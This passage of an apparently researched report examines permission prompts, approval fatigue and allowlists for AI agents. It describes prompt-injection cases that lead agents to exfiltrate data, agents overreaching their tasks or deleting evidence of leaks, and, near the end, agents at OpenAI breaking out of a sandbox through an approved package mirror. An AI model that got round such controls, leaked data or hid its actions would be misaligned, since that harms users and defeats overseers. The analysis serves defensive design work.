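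Hospitals have had this problem for decades with drug-ordering software. The software may warn a doctor about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. In many of those studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and the patient's records, and judged from 29.4 to 100 per cent of them appropriate. An override might be appropriate if, for example, the patient had taken the drug safely before.

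Two of the studies show that the override rate alone can be misleading. In one, doctors overrode 93 per cent of alerts about doses, and 88.8 per cent of those overrides were appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 10 per cent of the alerts. In the other, doctors overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about patients' kidney function, but only 29.4 per cent of those overrides were appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 55 per cent of the alerts.

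To learn whether people are paying attention, someone has to check individual decisions, as the hospital reviewers did, or plant a request that people should refuse, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's test is much better evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent figure.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. So the same people do push back when they have an opinion about the question. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may just prefer another way of doing the work.

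### Independent tests of agent approvals

People did better in two smaller studies by researchers with no product in the comparison. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, with no attacker involved. In one, for example, the assistant proposed to post publicly that the user was travelling.

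The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones. Four of the unrequested actions were outbound: the public post, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and two small purchases. Participants blocked 56 per cent of these. Seven of the 34 approved the public post, while 30 approved the call. Many travellers would welcome that call, so some of the approvals probably weren't mistakes.

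*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. In its main example, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an allowlist would pass the email and a plain approval prompt would give the user little reason to refuse.

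Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and asked each to make 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The 20 volunteers who saw plain prompts blocked 45 per cent of the malicious requests.

| Test | Share of questions that people should refuse | Share of those that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one command per session | One prompt per session, among dozens in the longer ones | 13.6% |
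| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People did worst in the test where bad requests were rarest, which is also the most realistic test in that respect. Someone who finds several suspicious requests among 12 will soon start looking for more, but a developer whose last 60 prompts were routine has no such cue. Rarity may not be the main cause, because the tests also differ in other ways. For example, Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command.

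### Browser warnings

Web browsers have asked far more people to make security decisions than any agent study has. Akhawe and Felt recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked past between 9 and 23 per cent of the warnings about sites that spread malicious software or impersonated other sites.

The browsers also warned users when they couldn't verify a site's identity. This may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site is just badly configured. Firefox users clicked past 33.0 per cent of these warnings and Chrome users past 70.2 per cent.

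Firefox's warning required three clicks to continue and Chrome's required one. Firefox also remembered the user's choice for a site by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. This affects the count as well as the behaviour, because someone who used a badly configured site every day would add one click-through to Firefox's total and one a day to Chrome's. People also chose their own browser. For both reasons, design can't explain the whole 37-point gap, but Akhawe and Felt reasonably conclude that it can change behaviour a great deal.

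If so, Anthropic's 13.6 per cent reflects the kind of prompt people were shown as much as the people themselves, and a better prompt might improve it.

The accuracy of a warning seems to matter too. People mostly obeyed the warnings about malicious sites, nearly all of which were correct, whereas many of the identity warnings were false alarms. Permission prompts for agents are more like the identity warnings, or hospital alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts, and that override rates at other hospitals had stayed high for 20 years.

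An agent's requests are probably harder to judge than browser warnings or drug alerts. Users who see a browser warning learn that something is probably wrong and are discouraged from continuing, while a permission prompt usually just gives them the choice to go ahead or not. A doctor can judge an alert from knowledge of the patient, but an agent's user may have less information than the agent about why an address came up. An attacker can also word a request so that it seems routine, while a dangerous combination of drugs isn't deliberately disguised.

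### Changes over months

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something after meeting it many times. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate without much thought. People bring this habit from other software, so the effect doesn't require a long session.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient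 in general.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as the cause, because they had no measure of code quality.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large medical centres overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013. The review also warns that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors less responsive to other types. If users react to agents' requests in the same way, frequent requests to edit files could make them less careful when an agent asks to send a file to a stranger.

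In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said their supervision of an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were.

### Fewer questions

Asking reviewers less often could help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that someone who gets five questions a day will judge them better than someone who gets 500. This is plausible, but the paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

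Yan's study tested this kind of screening on people. In one group, a model allowed eight of the day's 18 actions by itself and left ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This is a favourable case for screening, since the model removed only harmless questions. Participants also spent longer on each question, about 12 seconds on average, against 8 in the group that decided on all 18 actions. Yet they blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, against 59.6 per cent in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected improvement.

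A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. They mostly chose to be asked, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Compared with the group asked to approve every action, they answered about 11 questions instead of 18 but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach (95 per cent interval 8 to 32 points). Yan can't explain the difference. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

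The study asked 18 questions in a session of about 11 minutes, which may be too few to tire anyone, so it doesn't show that cutting hundreds of prompts a day would be useless. Anthropic's sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent, but that figure doesn't show whether fewer prompts help people catch dangerous commands. In the company's later test, people who had seen few prompts still caught only about 17 per cent of them. This suggests that fewer prompts don't make people good at catching dangerous commands, though they save time and may slow the decline in performance.

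### Warnings that interrupt at the right moment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested when to warn people. In the study, 303 participants did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Some participants saw a general notice at the start, some a small reminder with every response, and some an alert that stopped them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

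With the notice at the start, 8.6 per cent of people noticed something. The share rose to 20.0 per cent with the constant reminder, and to only 25.0 per cent with the alert that interrupted people at the right moment. These figures measure noticing rather than approval, so they can't be compared with those from the other studies.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent. In an email task, where the agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that people couldn't easily verify the emails even after the alert made them stop. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups. The alert's result in each task comes from somewhere between 20 and 33 people, so the email figure could easily be off by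 ten points.

Warnings may also reassure people. Participants who had missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards if they had seen reminders or alerts, and some took the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them.

Interrupting people also helped in older phishing research. Akhawe and Felt describe an Internet Explorer experiment in which fake sites deceived 90 per cent of people who saw a passive warning and 45 per cent of those who saw one that blocked the page.

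### Questions that show the consequence

An approval prompt is of little use if it doesn't show enough for the user to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt contributed to the damage. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises everything inside the script. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, many to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

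Hossain and colleagues measured how much better information helps. They gave each group of 20 volunteers a different version of the same requests.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
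| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last version quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction. The software takes these facts from its own record rather than the agent's account.

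Most of the improvement came from showing the facts. The gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There was no gain for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where the two fuller versions each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

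Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests, in a test where half the requests were malicious. Each prompt also took them 33 seconds, twice as long as the plain prompt. At that rate, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep that up. Detailed questions are therefore practical only if the gate asks few of them. This is a better reason to ask fewer questions than the hope that people will become more alert.

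### Questions about plans

Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites the coding agent Devin as an example. The user sees the plan before the work starts, when she is thinking about what she wants, and it describes steps in terms she can judge. The 39 per cent rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people do read plans. But nobody seems to have tested how many people catch a dangerous step planted in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands.

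A person reviewing a plan also can't see an attack that hasn't happened yet. The business owner would rightly approve a plan to read the invoices and email the summary to her accountant, because the agent wouldn't have opened the invoice with the planted line yet. Her approval protects her only if the gate then limits email to the recipient named in the plan, as it would with a task-derived destination.

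## Whether lists stay narrow under pressure of work

Someone who approves an agent's request often also decides how long the approval lasts. If a business owner lets her agent email an unfamiliar address once, she will have to approve the next email to that address too. If she clicks "don't ask again" instead, the address joins her list, and the agent can email it a year later without her approval. After a few months, the list contains every address she added this way, including those she approved carelessly.

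### Why entries accumulate

Suppose a developer's build stops because her agent needs a library from a site that isn't on the allowlist. She can restart it by adding the site, which takes a few seconds. The risk this creates is small and uncertain, and her employer will bear most of it. Six months later, the project no longer uses the library, but the old entry causes no errors, so nothing prompts her to delete it. If she does delete it and a forgotten script still needs the site, she will have broken the build.

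Network administrators have the same reason to leave old rules alone. *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules*, a guide to the network-settings checker Batfish, describes changes to firewall rules as among the riskiest network updates, because a small error can cut off important services or expose sensitive ones.

A gate's messages can also make it easier to add entries than to remove them. When GitHub's firewall blocks its Copilot agent, the warning includes the blocked address, which an administrator needs to add it to the allowlist. GitHub describes no similar notice for entries that have gone unused for months.

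Keeping a list narrow is also dull work. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health described it to Vorwerck as a tedious cycle of curating approved commands by hand, only for the gate to reject commands that chained several programs together. According to Anthropic, fatigue with approval prompts was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely. Both accounts come from Anthropic's promotion of auto mode, but the pressure they describe is plausible.

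### From one approval to no gate

There are several ways to get rid of a prompt, and they differ greatly in what they allow afterwards.

| What the user does | What the agent may do without asking | What still raises a question |
|---|---|---|
| Approves once | Only the action in question | The next off-list request, even to the same destination |
| Grants a standing permission | Act toward that destination again | Every other off-list destination |
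| Adds a wildcard | Act toward anything that fits a pattern | Requests outside the pattern |
| Switches the gate off | Anything | Nothing |

A wildcard rule allows every destination that matches a pattern, such as every address at an accounting firm. An owner who has already approved three people there may reasonably prefer a wildcard to being asked about a fourth.

Replacing 30 addresses with one wildcard makes an allowlist shorter but lets the agent reach more destinations. The list may also look just as strict after the owner switches the gate off, even though it no longer restricts the agent.

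### What Claude Code users had allowed by June 2026

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for Bash, the shell through which the agent runs commands. Such a rule lets matching commands run without a permission prompt.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command, and that another 43 per cent allow any program written in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If not, about 24 per cent of active users had such a rule.

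Anthropic adds that "that share", which it doesn't specify, was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That rate can't last long, but it suggests users were adding permissions much faster than they removed them.

The company also found that 62 per cent of users had either run Claude Code in bypass mode, which turns prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This group includes cautious people who clicked "don't ask again" only once. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, though a few heavy users could account for many of them.

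These figures predate the change that made auto mode the default. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. If a developer wrote a rule last year allowing all Python programs, and she now leaves auto mode for her most sensitive work, those programs will run there without a prompt.

Settings that developers share publicly look narrower. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories that contained agent configurations and found broad permission to run commands in 67 of them (2.5 per cent). The figure was 12.6 per cent among the 533 repositories with the kinds of files where such permissions usually appear. People probably don't publish most of the permissions they grant while working, which would explain much of the gap with Anthropic's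 data. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers found the repositories through lists and topics that advertise agent tools.

It can be hard to tell how much a rule permits. Kapner and colleagues' scanner first counted a wildcard for a common file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can launch other programs. But Claude Code still asks before the command is used that way. A second program, which the team had written to check the first, had the same error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. A developer trying to restart a build could as easily make the opposite mistake and think a rule permits less than it does.

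### When a command rule also opens the network

The settings data cover command rules, which don't specify destinations. Other network controls determine whether a command rule also removes the approval prompt for destinations.

Suppose a developer has allowed all Python programs and isn't using a sandbox. A Python program can upload a file, and Claude Code doesn't stop the command, so the developer never gets a chance to object to the site the program contacts.

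With the operating-system sandbox on, the command rule lets the same program run without a prompt, but the egress proxy still checks the site against the allowlist. This protection covers only commands that run inside the sandbox.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a configuration guide meant to let Claude Code work without approvals while keeping it off the web. The settings file allows every shell command, then denies Claude Code's two web tools and three named download commands. Those denials form a blocklist, and an ordinary script could contact a website without using anything on it. The file also turns on the sandbox, the setting that can block network access. Someone who copied the permissions but left out the sandbox would have a file that looks almost as strict but leaves the network open.

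Anthropic doesn't report how many of the users with broad rules had the sandbox on. The sandbox is off by default on developers' own computers, so for many of these users a command rule probably let the agent reach the network.

### What changes with experience

Experienced users more often let an agent act without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions.

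Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That can be a sensible way to supervise coding, where the user can usually undo a bad edit. It works less well for outbound actions, because by the time someone notices that the agent has emailed the wrong person, the message has arrived.

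Growing trust may not explain all of the rise. Anthropic points out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some users may have taken a while to set the product up as they wanted it. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by publication, someone had to start about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

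### Who may widen GitHub's list

The firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent is on by default, but according to GitHub, a repository administrator can add entries to the allowlist or turn the firewall off unless the organisation prevents it. Someone whose build is blocked can therefore usually remove the block without asking anyone.

The organisation's rules and the repository's rules combine. If the organisation allows 20 sites and a repository adds five, an agent working on that repository can reach 25. The repository's administrator can't delete the organisation's entries, so the custom list can't be narrower than the central one, even for a project that needs none of those sites.

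Until April 2026, administrators set the firewall separately for each repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* then announced central controls. An organisation can now force the firewall on or off for all its repositories, do the same with GitHub's recommended list, maintain its own list for all repositories, and prevent repositories from adding entries. To preserve existing behaviour, GitHub made each setting defer to the repository by default, so an organisation gets no new protection unless it changes the settings.

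Locking the firewall on prevents a frustrated team from turning it off to reach one missing site. Forbidding repositories from adding their own entries is harder to judge. Central control ensures that someone looks at every entry, but it can also make each list much wider. Suppose 40 repositories each need two sites that no other repository uses. If each adds its own, every list grows by two. If the organisation forbids this and puts all 80 sites on the central list, every repository can reach all 80.

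GitHub's setting for repository entries can only be enabled or disabled. An organisation that wants teams to propose entries and a security engineer to approve them must set up that process itself.

### Growth and errors in corporate firewalls

Agents' allowlists are too new for anyone to have followed them for years, but network firewalls have a longer record. Firewalls also use lists of permitted connections, which people change when something stops working.

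Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, analysed five years of saved firewall settings at two American universities.

| University | Firewalls | Lines added | Lines deleted | Added for each line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 365 | 249,595 | 118,571 | 2.1 |
| Wisconsin | 325 | 193,499 | 73,827 | 2.6 |

At Georgia Tech, the number of lines devoted to access rules grew about sixfold. New equipment accounted for part of the growth there and at Wisconsin, which began deploying its firewalls in January 2006 and had added about 260 by April 2010. Some of the lines block traffic or define groups of addresses, so Georgia Tech's firewalls don't necessarily let through six times as much.

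Administrators did delete rules, sometimes in large batches. Around January 2008, Georgia Tech removed hundreds of lines of access rules from several central routers after it had taken parts of the network out of service, which made the old rules visibly obsolete. When one project stops using a library, nothing may ever make the library's allowlist entry as visibly obsolete.

A 2009 survey by Chapple, D'Arcy and Striegel, with 101 valid responses from firewall administrators, found a similar pattern. The average set of rules was twice as large as in 2000, and administrators changed their rules often, according to Devil's Advocate Security's *An Analysis of Firewall Rulebase (Mis)Management Practices* (2009).

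Growth matters partly because long lists are less well kept than short ones. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) checked 84 corporate rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 common errors. More than 60 per cent contained a rule that allowed some machines to contact any destination with any service. More than 80 per cent let over 256 internal addresses send email directly to the outside, although normally only a few mail servers need to.

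Wool also gave each rule set a complexity score. For one of the two brands in the study, the score is the number of rules times the number of network connections on the firewall, plus the number of named addresses and groups. A firewall with 100 rules, four connections and 600 named items would score 1,000. The number of different errors rose with the score $C$ roughly as

$$\text{errors} \approx 8\log_{10} C - 10.$$

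A rule set with a complexity score of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with a score of 10,000 would have about 22. Doubling the complexity adds two or three errors.

Wool compared different firewalls, each at a single point in time, so the relationship doesn't prove that adding rules to a given firewall causes errors. Large companies may have both more complicated networks and more reasons for exceptions. The sample is also likely worse than average, because it came from organisations willing to buy auditing software from AlgoSec, a company Wool co-founded.

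Still, trained specialists managed these firewalls, and most of the rule sets contained a rule broad enough to make the narrower ones partly pointless. Agents' allowlists are often managed by developers or office workers who have other work to do and can add an entry with one click. A personal list for a short project can at least disappear when the project ends, while a company-wide firewall has to keep serving everyone.

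### One hundred decisions

A rough calculation shows how persistent approvals turn occasional mistakes into a lasting weakness. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of an agent's off-list requests lead somewhere unsafe, that whoever reviews them approves all the safe ones, and that every approval becomes a permanent entry. If the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the unsafe requests, the chance that the list contains at least one unsafe entry after 100 decisions is

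$$1-\bigl(1-0.005\,(1-c)\bigr)^{100}.$$

The table takes its values of $c$ from Anthropic's study of paid testers, which found catch rates of 13.6 per cent for people and 89 per cent for auto mode. The last column is for ten people who share one list and make 100 decisions each.

| Share of unsafe requests caught | Chance of an unsafe entry after 100 decisions | After 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
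| None | 39% | 99% |
| 13.6% | 35% | 99% |
| 89% | 5% | 42% |

A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of unsafe requests does little better than one who approves everything. A much better reviewer keeps one person's list fairly clean, but still has a 42 per cent chance of letting something unsafe onto a list that ten people share.

The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and the catch rates come from Anthropic's testers and classifier judging dangerous commands. Either might do better or worse with unfamiliar destinations. The calculation also treats each decision as independent, but an attacker who gets one request approved may send more like it. Auto mode's approvals don't normally become permanent entries, so its row shows what would happen if a company chose to save them.

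If each approval covered only one message, an attacker who got past the reviewer would have to do so again to receive another. A permanent entry lets the agent keep sending to him for as long as nobody checks the list. Single-message approvals wouldn't change the chance that at least one unsafe request gets through, because the reviewer would still make the same 100 decisions with the same errors.

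### Permissions that expire

The most direct remedy is to remove entries automatically. If permissions in the example lapsed after 20 further decisions, the chance that the list held an unsafe entry at any moment would be about 8 per cent at the lower catch rate, instead of 35 per cent and rising.

Claude Code already has one permission of this type. A skill, a reusable set of instructions for the agent, can come with advance approval for certain tools. Kapner and colleagues note that this approval ends when the user sends another message. It can still be too broad while it lasts, and they found broad approvals of this kind in 3.8 per cent of the repositories with agent configurations.

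*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a more general scheme. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan has an end date and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The agent's planning software can take these limits into account, so it can choose a route that needs fewer permissions or return a permission early. If legitimate work repeatedly requires the same loan, the owner may add that permission to the basic set. The list can therefore grow on evidence of repeated need, but the scheme is a proposal without published results on how well it works.

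*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 72 deal with what an agent has authority to do. Those 72 include ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to withdraw them or let them expire.

An approval could also expire when something changes, rather than on a set date. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) is about whether an old approval should hold after the agent's model, memory or phase of work has changed. An owner who let her agent email a supplier to arrange a delivery may not want that permission to still apply when the agent later handles a dispute with him.

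When permissions expire, the user has to approve the same sites again. If an agent regularly uses 30 sites and each permission lasts a week, she must answer about 30 repeat questions a week, which could cause approval fatigue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limiting standing permissions to routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. By that standard, an agent could keep permission to download from a well-known package registry for a long time, but not permission to send email, because a sent email can't be taken back.

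### A separate list for each task

If each task starts with its own permissions, none carry over from the previous task. However, it is hard to predict which permissions a task will need.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. The tasks drew on 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, each with a risk weight from 1 to 3. Noyan measured how much of the total risk weight each mechanism removed from an agent that would otherwise hold all 15 permissions.

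Limits based on the department removed 27.9 per cent. Adding a small language model that read the task description and predicted which permissions the task required raised this to 84.4 per cent. An accounts department may need to send external email on some days, but most of its tasks don't require this, so a list for the department has to be wider than a list for a single task.

In 21 of the 100 test tasks, the small model withheld at least one permission that the task required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for use should do this in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. The 84.4 per cent figure also counts these withheld permissions, so it overstates the useful reduction. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11 per cent of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model.

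An employee whose task fails one time in five will soon want a permanent exception, the same pressure that task lists were supposed to remove. Noyan's permissions are also broader than individual destinations. Permission to send external email covers every outside address, so a gate would still need a recipient list or a rule derived from the request. In a simulated variant, Noyan used a fixed allowlist instead of the model to decide about external email, and the share of tasks with a missing permission fell from 21 to 18 per cent.

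### A second person's review of each change

A company can also slow the growth of a list by requiring someone other than the blocked user to approve each addition. A reviewer whose own build isn't stalled has less reason to accept a wildcard where one address would do. The reviewer can ask for a reason and an owner for each entry, which gives someone a basis for deleting it later.

Wisconsin tried something similar in 2008, when the university stopped departments from changing their firewalls directly and made them submit changes to the central technology staff. Kim and colleagues report that the staff checked changes for consistency before uploading them. Lines of access rules still increased sharply over the five years, though new firewalls account for some of that, and nobody knows how much faster the lists would have grown without the reviews. Staff can check whether a new rule conflicts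 with the old ones without asking whether the old ones are still needed.

Software can make such reviews more useful. Batfish shows administrators the full effect of a change before they apply it, including whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't. The same method would suit an agent's allowlist. A reviewer who learns that a new wildcard admits 4,000 existing subdomains will probably consider it more carefully than one who sees only a line of text.

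Slow reviews give developers a reason to work around the gate. A developer who can get an allowlist entry approved in ten minutes will probably ask for it, but if approval takes three days, she may run the job on a machine that has no firewall.

### Lists built from observed traffic

A company can record where an agent actually connects instead of asking people what it needs. For example, it could let the agent run for a month on harmless work, log every destination, and then allow only those. In related work, Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker use firewall logs to reconstruct which rule led to each decision about real traffic and find rules that don't behave as intended.

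If the agent followed a planted instruction during the trial month, the log will include the attacker's site along with the legitimate ones, and an allowlist generated automatically from it would approve that site. Somebody therefore has to read the log first, going through a long series of mostly harmless entries.

Logs are a safer guide for deleting entries. An entry that no agent has used for 90 days is a good candidate, and removing it by mistake leads to one off-list request when someone needs it again. The gate could also record for a while what the shorter list would block, without blocking it, so that administrators can find mistakes before they affect users.

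Rare but legitimate destinations will still cause problems. A supplier the owner pays once a year has about a one in twelve chance of appearing in a month's log, and a 90-day rule would remove it from the list long before the next invoice.

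## Whether approved destinations are safe and the gate is in force

Even a short, well-kept allowlist gives little protection if an approved destination can pass data to strangers or if some of the agent's traffic bypasses the gate.

### Sites where anyone can post

Many coding agents need access to GitHub because their developers keep code there, but millions of strangers can publish on the same site. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows access to everything on it, including user-posted material, and that an agent could use such a site to move data out. Docker's filter checks the domain but doesn't inspect the traffic, so it treats an upload to a stranger's project the same as one to the developers' own.

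GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, gives a similar warning about its own ready-made list. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists about 170 domains that an administrator can approve with a single setting, which is off by default. Most belong to package registries and programming languages, but the list also includes Amazon's and Google's file storage services, where anyone can open an account. GitLab warns that data could leak through these domains and advises turning the setting on only when necessary.

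A business owner who approves her accountant's mailbox knows roughly who will read what her agent sends there. If she approves a public storage service and the agent uploads a file, who can read the file depends on whose storage space the agent chose, which a list of domains doesn't control.

A read-only rule normally prevents such uploads. Most sites also require an account for posting, but a capable agent that was never given one may find someone else's credentials. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found 14 working credentials in a public dataset. The credentials belonged to users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

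### A measured precedent from web browsers

Nobody seems to have measured how many agents' allowlists include a site that could leak data, but researchers have measured a similar weakness in websites. A website can send a visitor's browser a Content Security Policy, whose rules can include a list of the sites from which a page may load scripts, which are programs that run inside the page. The list is meant to protect visitors when an attacker has planted text in the page. The browser can't reliably tell that text from the rest, just as a model can't reliably recognise an injected instruction, so the policy limits where the planted text can load scripts from.

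Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, used a search engine's copy of the web to collect 26,011 different policies from about 1.7 million hosts. They then looked for ways an attacker who had already planted text could still run their own script. Fourteen of the 15 domains that policies most often approved for scripts hosted something that made this possible. As a result, 75.8 per cent of the policies had a list of approved script sources that an attacker could get around.

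This could happen even when the approved domains weren't malicious. A website's operator might approve a large service for one useful script, without knowing that its domain also offers functions that help an attacker. Some policies had simpler faults, such as allowing any script written directly into the page. Counting every kind of fault, the researchers judged that 94.7 per cent of the policies that tried to restrict scripts were ineffective.

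These figures count openings for attack, not attacks, and they concern incoming programs rather than outgoing data. A domain that is unsafe as a source of scripts may be harmless as a destination for an agent's data, or the reverse. But an agent's administrator has much the same task as the people who wrote those policies, most of whom got it wrong. Both must judge everything a domain can do, though they have a reason to look at only one part of it.

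Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing lists of sites with random codes. A website would mark each approved script with a code that changes every time the page loads, so an attacker couldn't guess it. By checking for exact public addresses, OpenAI similarly trusts individual items on a site rather than the whole site.

### Services with wider access than the agent

A service can be dangerous to approve even if no stranger can post there. Companies often run a package mirror, an internal server that downloads software packages from public registries and keeps copies. A coding agent's allowlist might contain only this mirror, but the mirror itself needs internet access to fetch new packages.

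As long as the mirror works as intended, the agent gets packages and nothing else. If the agent finds a weakness that lets it control the mirror's requests, it also gets the mirror's internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) puts this as a general rule, that an allowlist gives an agent the reach of any destination it can take over. In the worst case, the places an agent can reach are

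$$R(\text{agent}) = \bigcup_{d \in L} \bigl(\{d\} \cup R(d)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the allowlist and $R(d)$ is everything that destination $d$ can reach. If the only entry is a mirror with unrestricted internet access, the worst case is the whole internet.

The same reasoning applies to recipients, even when the software has no weakness. If the owner approves the address of a trade association's mailing list, her agent can write to every subscriber, and the association can add subscribers without telling her.

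InfoQ (2026) notes that developers already know this risk from conventional software. But an agent that can't finish its task may look for an unintended route through whatever it can reach, whereas an ordinary build script makes only the requests somebody wrote into it.

### The package mirror at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through an approved destination while the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI ran internally as a mirror. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the mirror had internet access only for downloading packages. The agents reached the open internet through previously unknown weaknesses in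 the mirror.

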